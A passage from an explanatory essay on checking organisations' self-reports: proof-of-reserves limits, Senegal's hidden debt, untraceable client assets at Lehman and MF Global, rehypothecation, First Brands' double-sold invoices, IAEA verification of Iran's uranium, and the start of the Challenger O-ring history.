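With *c* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 63%. With 300 omitted accounts it is 95%, and with 10 it is less than 10%. A few diligent customers can therefore protect everyone against an exchange that omits many small accounts, but they offer little protection if it omits a single huge account. The exchange may also know which customers have not logged in for years and omit those, in which case the real *c* is close to zero. A customer who finds an omission still has to convince other people that the complaint is genuine.

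The proof covers only debts to customers, so it cannot reveal a bank loan or a side agreement with a lender who has no account and no wish to complain. It also does not show that the exchange can pay. Exchanges publish separate evidence of the coins they hold, but they may have borrowed those coins for the day or pledged them to more than one lender.

Governments have far fewer creditors than a crypto exchange, and most of them employ people to track their loans, so a much larger share would probably check. Kessler recommends a simpler arrangement, a World Bank platform that automatically compares borrowers' records with lenders'. Indonesia has piloted it. The platform could probably have found many of Senegal's undeclared payments, because the lenders had them on record, but it would not find a loan that the borrower and the lender both wanted to hide.

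### Where matters stood in late 2026

IMF staff and the government agreed on a new three-year, $2.2 billion program in September 2026. The deal requires Senegal to seek a debt restructuring. It also depends on approval by the IMF's board and, according to allAfrica's *Senegal and IMF Strike $2.2bn Deal* (2026), on assurances of financing from others. The board must separately decide whether to waive the early repayment it could demand because of the misreporting.

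The board had not approved the loan by mid-November. The IMF still wanted a completed budget framework and a resolution of the hidden-debt issues, among other things, according to Ncube's *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (2026). Xalima's *Sénégal–FMI* (2026) reports that the rejection of the government's budget bills had made the talks harder.

Questions about disclosure have continued under the new government. In May, Global South World's *Senegal Under Scrutiny As Africa’s Debt Transparency Problem Deepens* reported that undisclosed financing deals worth €650 million had surfaced. The government said the deals were lawful and met the transparency requirements.

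The debt records have improved a good deal, mainly because Senegal reconciled them with all its creditors. The 2026 finance law also banned letters of comfort, which are informal assurances to lenders that can commit the state without appearing in its debt records. But in a review of the statistics based on a visit in March 2026, the IMF gave the debt figures its top rating for frequency and timeliness but judged that they largely failed its standards for accuracy and reliability. The IMF wants regular audits of the debt in addition to the one that follows each presidential election, and the government has promised to strengthen its audit practices.

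## Client assets that could not be traced at Lehman Brothers and MF Global

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the records of its London arm listed $35.2 billion of clients' securities. Some clients waited until 2015 for the last of what they were due. MF Global, an American futures broker, failed in October 2011 with about $1.6 billion of its customers' money missing. Even if a broker's books are complete and correct, a client may be unable to learn from them who will return her securities, because that depends on other firms.

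### One bond in four sets of books

Hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, borrow much of their money from prime brokers. A prime broker is a bank or securities firm that lends to a fund, handles its trades and keeps its securities. The fund pledges those securities as collateral, which is property that secures a loan, and its contract often lets the broker pledge them again to borrow money for itself. This reuse, called rehypothecation, is a cheap way for the broker to raise money.

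*Collateral Reuse and Balance Sheet Space* (Singh, 2017) explains that the broker owes the client an equivalent bond, not the same one, just as someone who borrows a $20 bill can repay with a different $20 bill. Nobody therefore needs to keep track of any particular bond. Once the broker has pledged the bond onward, the client is in roughly the same legal position as someone who has given up ownership, and can do very little if the broker fails.

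Suppose a hedge fund owns a bond worth $100 and pledges it to its prime broker for a loan of $80. The broker pledges the bond to a bank and borrows $80 itself, and the bank does the same with a money market fund. The four firms then have these positions in their books:

| Firm | Has a claim to the bond against | Must return the bond to |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund | Prime broker | Nobody |
| Prime broker | Bank | Hedge fund |
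| Bank | Money market fund | Prime broker |
| Money market fund | Nobody, since it has the bond | Bank |

Every entry is correct. An auditor who wrote to all four firms would receive honest replies that agree with each other.

Suppose the prime broker then fails. The hedge fund offers to repay its $80 and asks for the bond, but the broker doesn't have it and can't repay the bank to get it back. The bank may sell the bond for $100, keep the $80 it lent and owe the other $20 to the failed broker. The hedge fund would have to claim that $20 alongside the broker's other creditors. If the broker's administrators find $80 to repay the bank, the hedge fund may get the bond back. If the bank fails too, the money market fund may sell the bond. The outcome depends on which firms fail, in what order, and how much each can still pay, and no firm's books show any of this. The hedge fund may not know that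 the money market fund is involved.

American rules limit how much of a client's property a broker can put at risk in this way, by letting it reuse securities worth no more than 140% of what the client owes it. In Singh's example, a client has pledged $500 of securities and owes $200, so the broker may reuse $280. If the broker fails and the client recovers none of the $280, the client can presumably set its $200 debt against the loss and loses $80. If the broker could reuse all $500, the client could lose $300.

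Britain has no such cap, although most British brokers agree to a limit in their client contracts. According to Markets Media's *Collateral loopholes eyed*, many brokers' contracts let them avoid the American cap by transferring an American client's collateral to a British subsidiary, usually under a clause headed "Consent to Loan or Pledge".

### How much collateral firms reused

In the example, three firms each received $100 of collateral, which makes $300 in all from one $100 bond. The reuse rate is therefore 3. This was also about the average for the whole market in 2007, according to estimates that Manmohan Singh published at the International Monetary Fund, some of them with James Aitken:

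| End of year | Collateral supplied by its original owners | Collateral received by the large banks | Reuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $3.4 trillion | $10.0 trillion | 3.0 |
| 2010 | $2.4 trillion | $5.8 trillion | 2.4 |
| 2015 | $3.1 trillion | $5.6 trillion | 1.8 |

*Deleveraging After Lehman* (Aitken and Singh, 2009) found that reuse fell after Lehman's collapse partly because investors feared losing their collateral if another broker failed. *Velocity of Pledged Collateral* (Singh, 2011) put the total reduction at $4 trillion to $5 trillion. A rough breakdown based on the table attributes about $2.9 trillion of the drop from 2007 to 2010 to owners supplying less collateral and about $1.3 trillion to banks reusing it less.

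Singh compiled these rough figures by hand from footnotes in the annual reports of 10 to 15 large banks, because no official statistics existed. In 2007 the market was larger than the usual broad measure of the American money supply, but regulators were not counting it. Singh and Aitken (2010), in *The (Sizable) Role of Rehypothecation in the Shadow Banking System*, concluded that the shadow banking system, which provides credit outside ordinary banks, was at least 50% bigger than anyone had documented.

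Singh doesn't think reuse is bad in itself. He compares it to a bank lending out its deposits. When firms reuse less collateral, markets become safer but less liquid.

### What the administrators found in London

Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, was the group's main European broker. It relied on its parent in New York for cash, and the parent announced on 15 September 2008 that it could no longer pay. At 7:56 that morning, the High Court put LBIE into administration, a British insolvency procedure, under accountants from PwC. They took over more than 2,000 computer applications and open positions with about 6,000 counterparties, but had no cash for salaries.

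At the time, AsianInvestor's *Lehman factor imperils hedge funds* reported that securities a fund had fully paid for and held in its own name appeared to be safe. A fund that had pledged assets for a loan would be an unsecured creditor for them, with no special claim to any property. The distinction was clear in law, but someone still had to find the securities. The $35.2 billion in LBIE's records was supposed to be segregated, meaning separate from Lehman's own property. A year later, PwC's *Joint Administrators’ progress report* (2009) accounted for it as follows:

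| Client securities at 15 September 2008 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Returned to clients | 13.3 |
| Lost through falling market prices | 5.4 |
| Redeemed and held as cash | 0.4 |
| In accounts that the administrators controlled | 8.9 |
| At Lehman companies in New York and Tokyo | 6.9 |
| Frozen by other custodians | 0.3 |
| Total | 35.2 |

The hardest part was the $6.9 billion of securities that LBIE had recorded as its clients' but that sister companies held. Those companies were in their own insolvency proceedings, and the administrators did not know when or whether they would recover the securities. The New York broker had also kept operating for four more days, until a trustee took over on 19 September, and about 90% of the lines of stock it held had some movement in that time.

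LBIE's own records were hard to use as well. It had more than 840,000 pending or failed trades. Its core securities records were on a Lehman mainframe that Barclays had acquired when it bought the American business. Clients filed claims in New York for securities that LBIE was already claiming on their behalf.

Even after a security was found, its ownership could still be unclear. Lehman companies had passed securities among themselves so routinely that the ownership of about $6.0 billion of securities was in doubt. The administrators took the question to court in 2009, and the Court of Appeal decided mostly in LBIE's favor in October 2011.

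The administrators reached an agreement with the New York broker in October 2012 that brought in over $9 billion for clients. They paid out most of it in September 2013 and the rest by June 2015. Clients in this group eventually received 110% of the value of their claims. In total, LBIE returned more than £23 billion to clients and paid its unsecured creditors in full with interest, according to *LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The administration ended on 8 October 2025, after 17 years.

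Singh argues that critics have blamed rehypothecation too much for this. LBIE appears to have broken the existing rules on keeping client property separate, and a cap on reuse does not protect the clients of a broker that ignores the rules. Singh thinks clients who had agreed to broad reuse simply misjudged how risky Lehman was. He seems right about the cap, but a client could hardly judge the risk well without knowing how much of its property the broker had reused on a given day, and it would have had to take the broker's word for that.

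### Whose money was it?

Clients' cash was in a worse state than their securities. A British broker holds client money in trust, so the money should go back to clients rather than to the broker's creditors. LBIE used a permitted method in which clients' payments first went into its own bank accounts. Each business day it calculated how much client money it should have held at the previous day's close and moved that amount into separate accounts.

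This method always leaves some recent payments in the firm's own accounts. LBIE did its last calculation on the morning of Friday 12 September and was insolvent by Monday morning, so it never separated the money that arrived on Friday. The larger problem was that LBIE had apparently never recognized vast sums as client money. It had also deposited at least $1 billion of the client money it had separated in a sister bank in Germany, which failed too. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012) describes a failure "on a truly spectacular scale".

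The court had to decide who could share in the pool of client money. If two clients had each paid in $100 and LBIE had separated only one payment, the court could give that client the whole $100 in the pool or give each client $50. By three votes to two, the justices favored $50 each. All clients with a right to client money share in the pool, whether or not the firm separated theirs, and any client money that can still be identified in the firm's own accounts also goes into the pool. All five justices agreed that the trust begins when the firm receives the money.

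UKSC Blog's *Case comment in the matter of Lehman Brothers International Europe* notes that the ruling spared the other clients a painstaking attempt to trace their money. They could use their contracts to prove what LBIE owed them. Clients whose money LBIE had handled correctly bore part of the cost.

The case had taken almost three years, and the protected clients then waited longer than the unprotected ones. By June 2014 the pool had paid two installments, of 23.2% and 25%. LBIE had finished repaying the principal of its ordinary unsecured debts in April, and by then hundreds of clients had exchanged their client money claims for ordinary ones.

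### MF Global's daily reports

American futures brokers must also keep customers' money apart from their own. They calculate every day whether the separate accounts contain enough, and report the result to regulators. MF Global was still reporting a surplus in its last week.

RCM Alternatives' *Damning Evidence in the MF Global Case* reports that MF Global claimed an excess of $633 million for Wednesday 26 October 2011 when it actually had a deficit of $341 million, an error of almost $1 billion. On Thursday the true deficit was over $413 million, but a $540 million manual adjustment and the omission of $200 million in outgoing transfers kept the reported figure positive. The firm filed for bankruptcy on Monday 31 October. According to Fulcrum (2012), it eventually put Friday's closing shortfall at $891 million.

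More frequent reports would not have helped much, because regulators already received one every day. The problem was that the figures came from the firm itself, which was short of cash and moving it around in a hurry. Regulators could have asked the banks for the customer account balances. They would still have needed a reliable figure for what the firm owed its customers, but half of the calculation would have come from the banks. American futures regulators have since arranged to receive these balances directly from the banks.

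James Giddens, the trustee who liquidated MF Global's brokerage, had to reconstruct its transfers afterwards. His office counted 47 bank accounts at eight institutions (Office of James W. Giddens, 2012). In October 2011, some 840 transfers of more than $10 million each passed through these accounts, worth about $327 billion in total, along with roughly 20,000 smaller transfers worth about $9 billion. The large transfers made up only 4% of the total number but 97% of the money, which presumably made the work much easier. The missing $1.6 billion was less than half a percent of the money moved that month.

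By 6 February 2012, the office of James W. Giddens, the trustee liquidating MF Global, had done most of the tracing and dated the start of the shortfall to 26 October 2011. MF Global had sent customers' money to banks and trading partners to cover overdrafts and demands for collateral, as the Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform* explains. Giddens concluded that management had failed to expand the treasury department and its technology as the business grew, according to PR Newswire's *James W. Giddens, Trustee for the Liquidation of MF Global Inc., Submits* (2012).

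About $900 million of the shortfall affected customers trading in the United States, and $700 million affected those trading on foreign exchanges. Giddens (2012) told the US Senate that he and the British administrators also disagreed about whether English law had required the firm to separate the $700 million.

Even the size of the shortfall was uncertain long afterwards. Louis Freeh, the trustee for MF Global's parent company, thought it might be as small as $6 million, or that there might be a surplus of $120 million. The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global* reported that a lawyer for customers put it in the hundreds of millions. They probably made different assumptions about how much money would still come in.

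By June 2013, American futures customers had 89% of their money back. The trustee repaid the rest in 2014, about two and a half years after the collapse.

### How long the assets were untraceable

The recoveries are good evidence that the assets were traceable in principle, but not proof, because customers can be repaid in full even if nobody finds the original money. For example, LBIE's administrators recovered a great deal by negotiating settlements, and Giddens considered claims against MF Global's former officers and directors. The reconstruction of MF Global's transfers is better evidence because it shows that the banks' records were good enough to trace the money.

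MF Global's shortfall began five days before the firm went bankrupt, and the trustee first gave an account of it 14 weeks after the bankruptcy. A customer deciding on 27 October whether to withdraw her money needed that information within days.

Movement makes this worse, because a check on where assets are goes out of date as soon as they move. At Lehman's New York broker, about 90% of the lines of stock moved in the five business days from 15 to 19 September. If the same share of the remaining lines had moved each day, that share would have been about 37%:

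1 − 0.10^(1/5) ≈ 0.37

If a verifier had taken one day to check the list, 63% of its lines would still have been unchanged. After three days, only 25% would have been unchanged, and the verifier would have had to work through later transactions to check the rest. Brokers' holdings normally change more slowly than they did that week, but AI agents that trade around the clock could make them change faster.

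The verifier can either work faster than the assets move or stop them from moving. Auditors who count stock often ask a warehouse to hold deliveries for the day, and insolvency has a similar effect on a broker. This is partly why administrators could trace assets that regulators could not. A regulator can't easily freeze a broker that may still be healthy, because the freeze could ruin the firm. Freezing assets is also expensive for their owners. LBIE's clients could not sell securities that lost $5.4 billion in value in a year.

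### Selling the same invoice twice

In a more recent case, First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, owing about $11 billion. It had raised money on its receivables, which are its customers' unpaid invoices. The company's advisers told the bankruptcy court that they were investigating whether it had sold some receivables more than once.

Federal prosecutors charged the founder, Patrick James, in January 2026. They allege that he obtained billions of dollars in loans by deception from 2018 to 2025 (Parlato, 2026, *Who Really Killed First Brands?*). The alleged fraud includes $2.3 billion of fabricated receivables (Bawa, 2026, *First Brands $2.3B Fraud (2025)*). James has denied the charges. Two executives have confessed, but *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (Parlato, 2026) treats whether James directed the fraud as an open question. A judge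 has since rejected the company's reorganization plan and ordered its liquidation (Law360, *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*).

A lender can expose an invented invoice by asking the customer whether it owes the money. The same check won't expose a real invoice that the borrower has sold twice, because the customer does owe the money and will say so to both lenders. Each lender has a genuine invoice and a valid contract, and neither can find anything wrong without seeing the other's list of invoices.

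A borrower who sells the same $100 invoice to two lenders has promised both of them the invoice's only payment. This differs from rehypothecation, where every firm that passes on a bond knows that it must get one back.

Lenders could catch a borrower selling the same invoice twice by comparing their lists, but most of them would have to take part. Ten lenders form 45 possible pairs. If five share their lists, they cover only 10 of those pairs, so they would catch about 22% of the invoices sold to two lenders chosen at random. If eight share, they cover 28 pairs, or about 62%. But a dishonest borrower would sell the second copy to a lender that does not share its list, rather than choosing at random.

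### What transaction reports can show

Regulators know much more about collateral than they did in 2008. Since 2020, for example, European Union rules have required both sides of a securities loan or similar securities-backed deal to report it by the next working day. The regulator can compare the two reports and add up how much of a given bond issue each firm has received and passed on.

The reports can't show which client's bond a firm has passed on, because bonds of the same issue are interchangeable. Suppose a bank has received $300 of a bond from clients, owns another $100 of it and has pledged $200 to other lenders. The usual estimate assumes that it pledged a proportional mix of the two:

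$200 × 300 / (300 + 100) = $150

On that assumption, $150 of the pledged bonds came from clients. The true figure could be anything from $100, if the bank pledged all of its own bonds first, to $200, if it pledged none of them. Even if every number in the report is correct, the report does not show the true figure. Such reports also don't establish who is legally entitled to what, which took the courts years to decide at LBIE. They wouldn't have helped First Brands' lenders either, because invoices are not securities.

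Some collateral reuse now happens too fast to appear in published figures. Singh reports in *Collateral velocity is disappearing behind a digital curtain* that the market for pledged collateral has grown to $13 trillion, with a reuse rate still near 2.0. But JP Morgan has a digital platform on which firms can borrow against collateral for a few hours, typically from morning to afternoon. The bank confirmed to Singh that its quarterly figures omit these loans, because it measures collateral at the end of each day. Singh warns that regulators could also miss this activity if their reporting rules stay tied to the end of the day.

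## Nuclear inspectors' loss of continuity of knowledge in Iran

Reports about enriched uranium should be among the easiest to check, because it is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. Iran reported its stock to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, whose inspectors measured it regularly until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Since then, the agency has been unable to establish how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is.

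Iran is the reporter, the agency is the verifier, and the principal is the agency's member states, which act through its Board of Governors. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to supply accounts of its nuclear material and designs of its nuclear facilities, and to let inspectors in to check both. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location.

### How inspectors check a stock of uranium

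Suppose Iran declares that a cylinder holds 22 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, meaning that 60% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors can weigh the cylinder, and they can measure its radiation or take a sample to find the enrichment. This gives them a physical check on the declaration, because editing the records doesn't change the cylinder's weight.

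Measuring every cylinder on every visit would take too long, so inspectors attach seals that break if a cylinder is opened and install cameras that record the storeroom between visits. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, a measurement from March is still valid in June. This unbroken record is the agency's continuity of knowledge. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again, although the gap does not mean that anyone has taken any.

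Where material moves in and out, inspectors also draw up a balance for each period:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.8 kg, then 0.2 kg is unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so this may mean nothing. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.2 kg, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the balance is then

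√(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 kg

An alarm set at 0.66 kg would go off by mistake about 5% of the time and would catch a real loss of 1.32 kg about 95% of the time. But the errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles. If the standard error is 20 kg, a loss would have to be about 66 kg to be caught as reliably. Seals and cameras can show that someone opened a container even if the amount taken is too small to detect in the balance.

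Inspectors cannot complete the balance without measuring the closing stock. In the example, the unaccounted amount would be 110 kg minus an unknown number. If they used the 110 kg that the books predict instead of a measurement, the unaccounted amount would be zero whatever had happened to the uranium.

### How much matters, and how soon

The agency decided long ago how large a loss of nuclear material it should be able to detect and how quickly. It measures losses in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The time limits are based on how long it would take to turn each material into bomb parts.

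| Material | Significant quantity | Time limit for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These limits are performance targets for the agency itself. It can use them to decide how often to inspect and to recognize when it has gone too long without inspecting.

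The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives a total of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. That portion is less than 5% of the stock by weight, but it contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, similarly told the Associated Press that the material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, though he added that this did not mean it had one. The 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5% was almost 14 times as heavy but amounted to only about four significant quantities.

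Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's earlier reports, its own past inspections and the plants' operating records. That 8 kg contained at most about 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity, so the uncertainty was well within the agency's limits. After the inspectors left, the uncertainty extended to the entire stock.

### The centrifuge records, 2021 to 2022

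The agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement requires. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges and the right to visit undeclared places at short notice. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

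Under a temporary arrangement that the two sides extended several times, the cameras in the workshops kept running but Iran held the recordings. Later in 2021, according to the research organization Crisis Group, Grossi told the Board that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time and had recently significantly further declined". In November he reported that talks in Tehran had been inconclusive. Crisis Group also recorded that the repeated extensions were making it hard to restore the record and that Iran was denying access to a workshop in Karaj.

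In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Grossi warned that the damage to continuity of knowledge would be fatal within three or four weeks unless Iran reversed the decision. Iran did not, and the agency later concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made.

Inspectors cannot repair this gap by counting centrifuges later. Suppose the workshops made 500 while nobody was watching, and Iran then showed inspectors 400. The inspectors would have no production figure to compare with their count. Uranium is easier to account for because it comes from uranium declared earlier. If a country enriches some of its 5% stock to 60%, the 5% stock shrinks.

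The missing centrifuge records became more serious once inspectors could no longer monitor the uranium either. A secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium. When the agency could still measure the declared stock every month, it had a good chance of noticing if Iran removed uranium to supply such a plant.

### After the bombing

Inspectors stopped work on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn them all from Iran for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 30 July the agency wrote to Iran that the one-month time limit for verifying highly enriched uranium had passed.

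Some inspections resumed in late August, and in September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how to restart the rest. On 20 November Iran declared the agreement terminated, but it continued to let inspectors into some of the unbombed sites. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 unbombed sites, all but a power plant at an early stage of construction that held no nuclear material. Those 12 were 55% of Iran's 22 declared facilities, which made coverage look respectable even though they did not include any of the four declared enrichment plants or the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

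On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the inspections stopped. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

If one check of the highly enriched uranium fell due each month after 13 June 2025, the agency's successive reports stand as follows:

| Report | Monthly checks missed | The agency's position |
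|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | 4 | It had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed sites |
| 27 February 2026 | 8 | It could not verify the size of the uranium stock at the bombed sites |
| 4 June 2026 | 11 | It could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stock at all |
| 1 September 2026 | 14 | It had received no information from Iran on any declared facility or material in the past three months |
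| 13 November 2026 | 17 | It was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant it had never inspected |

The next check falls due on 13 December 2026.

The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), limits the stock that the agency could not verify to material at the bombed sites. Its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), does not limit it to those sites, because inspectors no longer had access to the undamaged sites either, apart from Bushehr. In both reports, the agency also said that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how many centrifuges the country had.

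The agency has never inspected Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran notified the agency of the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to a visit. Inspectors planned to go the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Until February 2021 Iran followed a rule that required it to supply a plant's design as soon as it decided to build one. The older rule, which Iran says applies again, normally requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The agency does not accept that Iran can change the rule by itself. Earlier notice would probably have allowed inspectors to see the plant before the war.

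### What a future count could show

To account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025, inspectors would start with 440.9 kg, but they do not know what Iran has added or removed, or what is left. Satellite pictures show vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels but not what they carried.

People can easily mistake an old estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile for a current one. In November 2025 the Associated Press wrote that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg, and the same number was still in the news a year later. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the IAEA's estimate is for 13 June 2025. It was a good estimate for that day but has become less useful since, which readers can't tell from the number alone.

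Inspectors can sometimes recover from a long gap in their knowledge. If they returned and found 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, along with the expected amounts of every other grade, they could rule out any large diversion of the declared stock, however long they had been away. They would still have to consider whether Iran had uranium it never declared.

A shortfall would be much harder to interpret. Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe, reported in September 2026 that the agency believed more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium had survived the bombing, in the Isfahan tunnels and at Natanz. If inspectors found 200 kg, all enriched to 60%, the missing 240.9 kg would contain up to 145 kg of uranium-235, almost six significant quantities. The missing uranium might be under the rubble, or Iran might have moved it. If Iran recorded it as destroyed, the accounts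 would balance, but to check that claim inspectors would have to find and measure uranium scattered through the debris of a bombed plant. The bombing therefore damaged the physical evidence needed to check Iran's records, as well as inspectors' access to it.

### Iran's argument and the agency's reply

In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That September its ambassador argued more fully that international law lets a state suspend a treaty obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or fundamentally change the circumstances (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He said that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors because it was unsafe for them to stay, and that Iran was not to blame for the loss of continuity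 of knowledge because the war had caused it. He also pointed out that in 25 years of inspections the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram".

The agency replied that Iran's duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of perceived threats, and that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. It offered to discuss how inspectors could reach the bombed sites. France, Germany, Britain and the United States added that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented access (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The United States was not a neutral party on this point because it had bombed the sites.

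Najafi is right that the agency stopped inspecting first, and a state can hardly guarantee inspectors' safety in a tunnel that may soon be bombed. But that danger is a weak explanation for the missing paperwork. Iran also has to send a written report on the bombed sites and their material, which it could do without letting anyone into a tunnel. The agency had even offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. Najafi's claim that Iran has not suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

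Iran's better argument against sending the report is that its enemies could use the uranium locations listed in it to choose bombing targets. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and stressed the need for confidentiality. The risk of attack does not release Iran from the agreement, but it makes a refusal to report weaker evidence of cheating than it would be in peacetime.

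To find Iran in breach under Article 19 of its safeguards agreement, the Board need only find that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board made this finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, because Iran had failed to explain possible undeclared material and activities. Najafi argued that the Board could not find Iran in breach without credible evidence, and that the agency had never verified a diversion. But under Article 19 missing evidence is enough, as it is for an auditor's disclaimer of opinion. At least in principle, this rule removes a reporting organization's incentive to win the argument by withholding evidence.

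### What the time limit achieved

Forty-seven days after the inspectors stopped work, and 17 days after the one-month limit had passed, the agency told Iran that verification was overdue. It only had to compare the date with a limit it had written down in advance for all countries, without accusing Iran of taking uranium or judging whether Iran was honest.

This case was easy to recognize because everybody could see that bombs had fallen and the inspectors had left. The loss of the centrifuge records was more gradual and is a better comparison. No monthly limit applied to the workshops, and the agency kept extending its temporary arrangement while its confidence declined. Grossi warned the Board repeatedly, but there was no date after which the check automatically counted as failed. A written limit might have forced an earlier decision, though Iran could still have refused access.

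The limit gave the agency no way to regain access and set no date for the Board to respond. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and the four Western governments described a report to the UN Security Council as the mandatory next step. The Board still waited almost 15 months, which those governments called patience. It voted for the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The formal ground was Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains, and not the overdue monthly checks.

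Waiting may have been reasonable if it gave diplomacy a chance, and an earlier referral might have achieved nothing. But the delay shows that a deadline for the verifier accomplishes little if the principal doesn't have one too.

At a Security Council meeting in late October, Grossi appealed to Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran answered in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, but promised to resume them in full once conditions allowed. The agency says its inspectors could return at short notice and has suggested that Iran begin with "technical and gradual measures".

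## The gradual loss of safety assurance before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Seven people died in each accident. NASA, the US space agency, had certified both shuttles as ready to fly, although the faults that destroyed them had appeared on many earlier flights. NASA's engineers could examine the damage after nearly every flight, unlike the nuclear inspectors who lost track of Iran's uranium because they could no longer reach it. But over the years, managers stopped treating the damage as a warning.

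Certification passed through four levels. The contractors signed first, then project managers at NASA's centers, then the shuttle program manager in Houston, and headquarters held the last review. Headquarters was the principal, since it based its decision to fly mainly on other people's reports. For the boosters that failed on Challenger, the reporters were the contractor, Morton Thiokol, and the project office at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama. NASA relied on the reviews and its own safety staff to verify their reports.

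### Seals without a reliable backup

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Thiokol made them in steel segments, and workers at the launch site sealed each "field joint" between segments with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. Putty in front of the rings kept the hot gas away from them. When the motor fired, rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap it had to seal. If that ring failed, the secondary ring would take over.

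The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the joint problem to a 1977 test. Thiokol had expected pressure to close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened slightly, and later tests showed that the secondary O-ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol thought the opening was less serious, and Thiokol and Marshall were still arguing about its size when Challenger was lost.

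Marshall accepted in 1982 that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup. That December it moved the joint from category 1R, where R stands for redundant, to category 1, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Most of the paperwork continued to list the joint as 1R, and one tracking system still did five weeks after the accident.

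### The record, flight by flight

Ships recovered the spent boosters from the sea, and engineers took the joints apart. The nozzle joints at the bottom of each booster also had two O-rings.

| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next headquarters review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Headquarters accepted that some erosion might recur |
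| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
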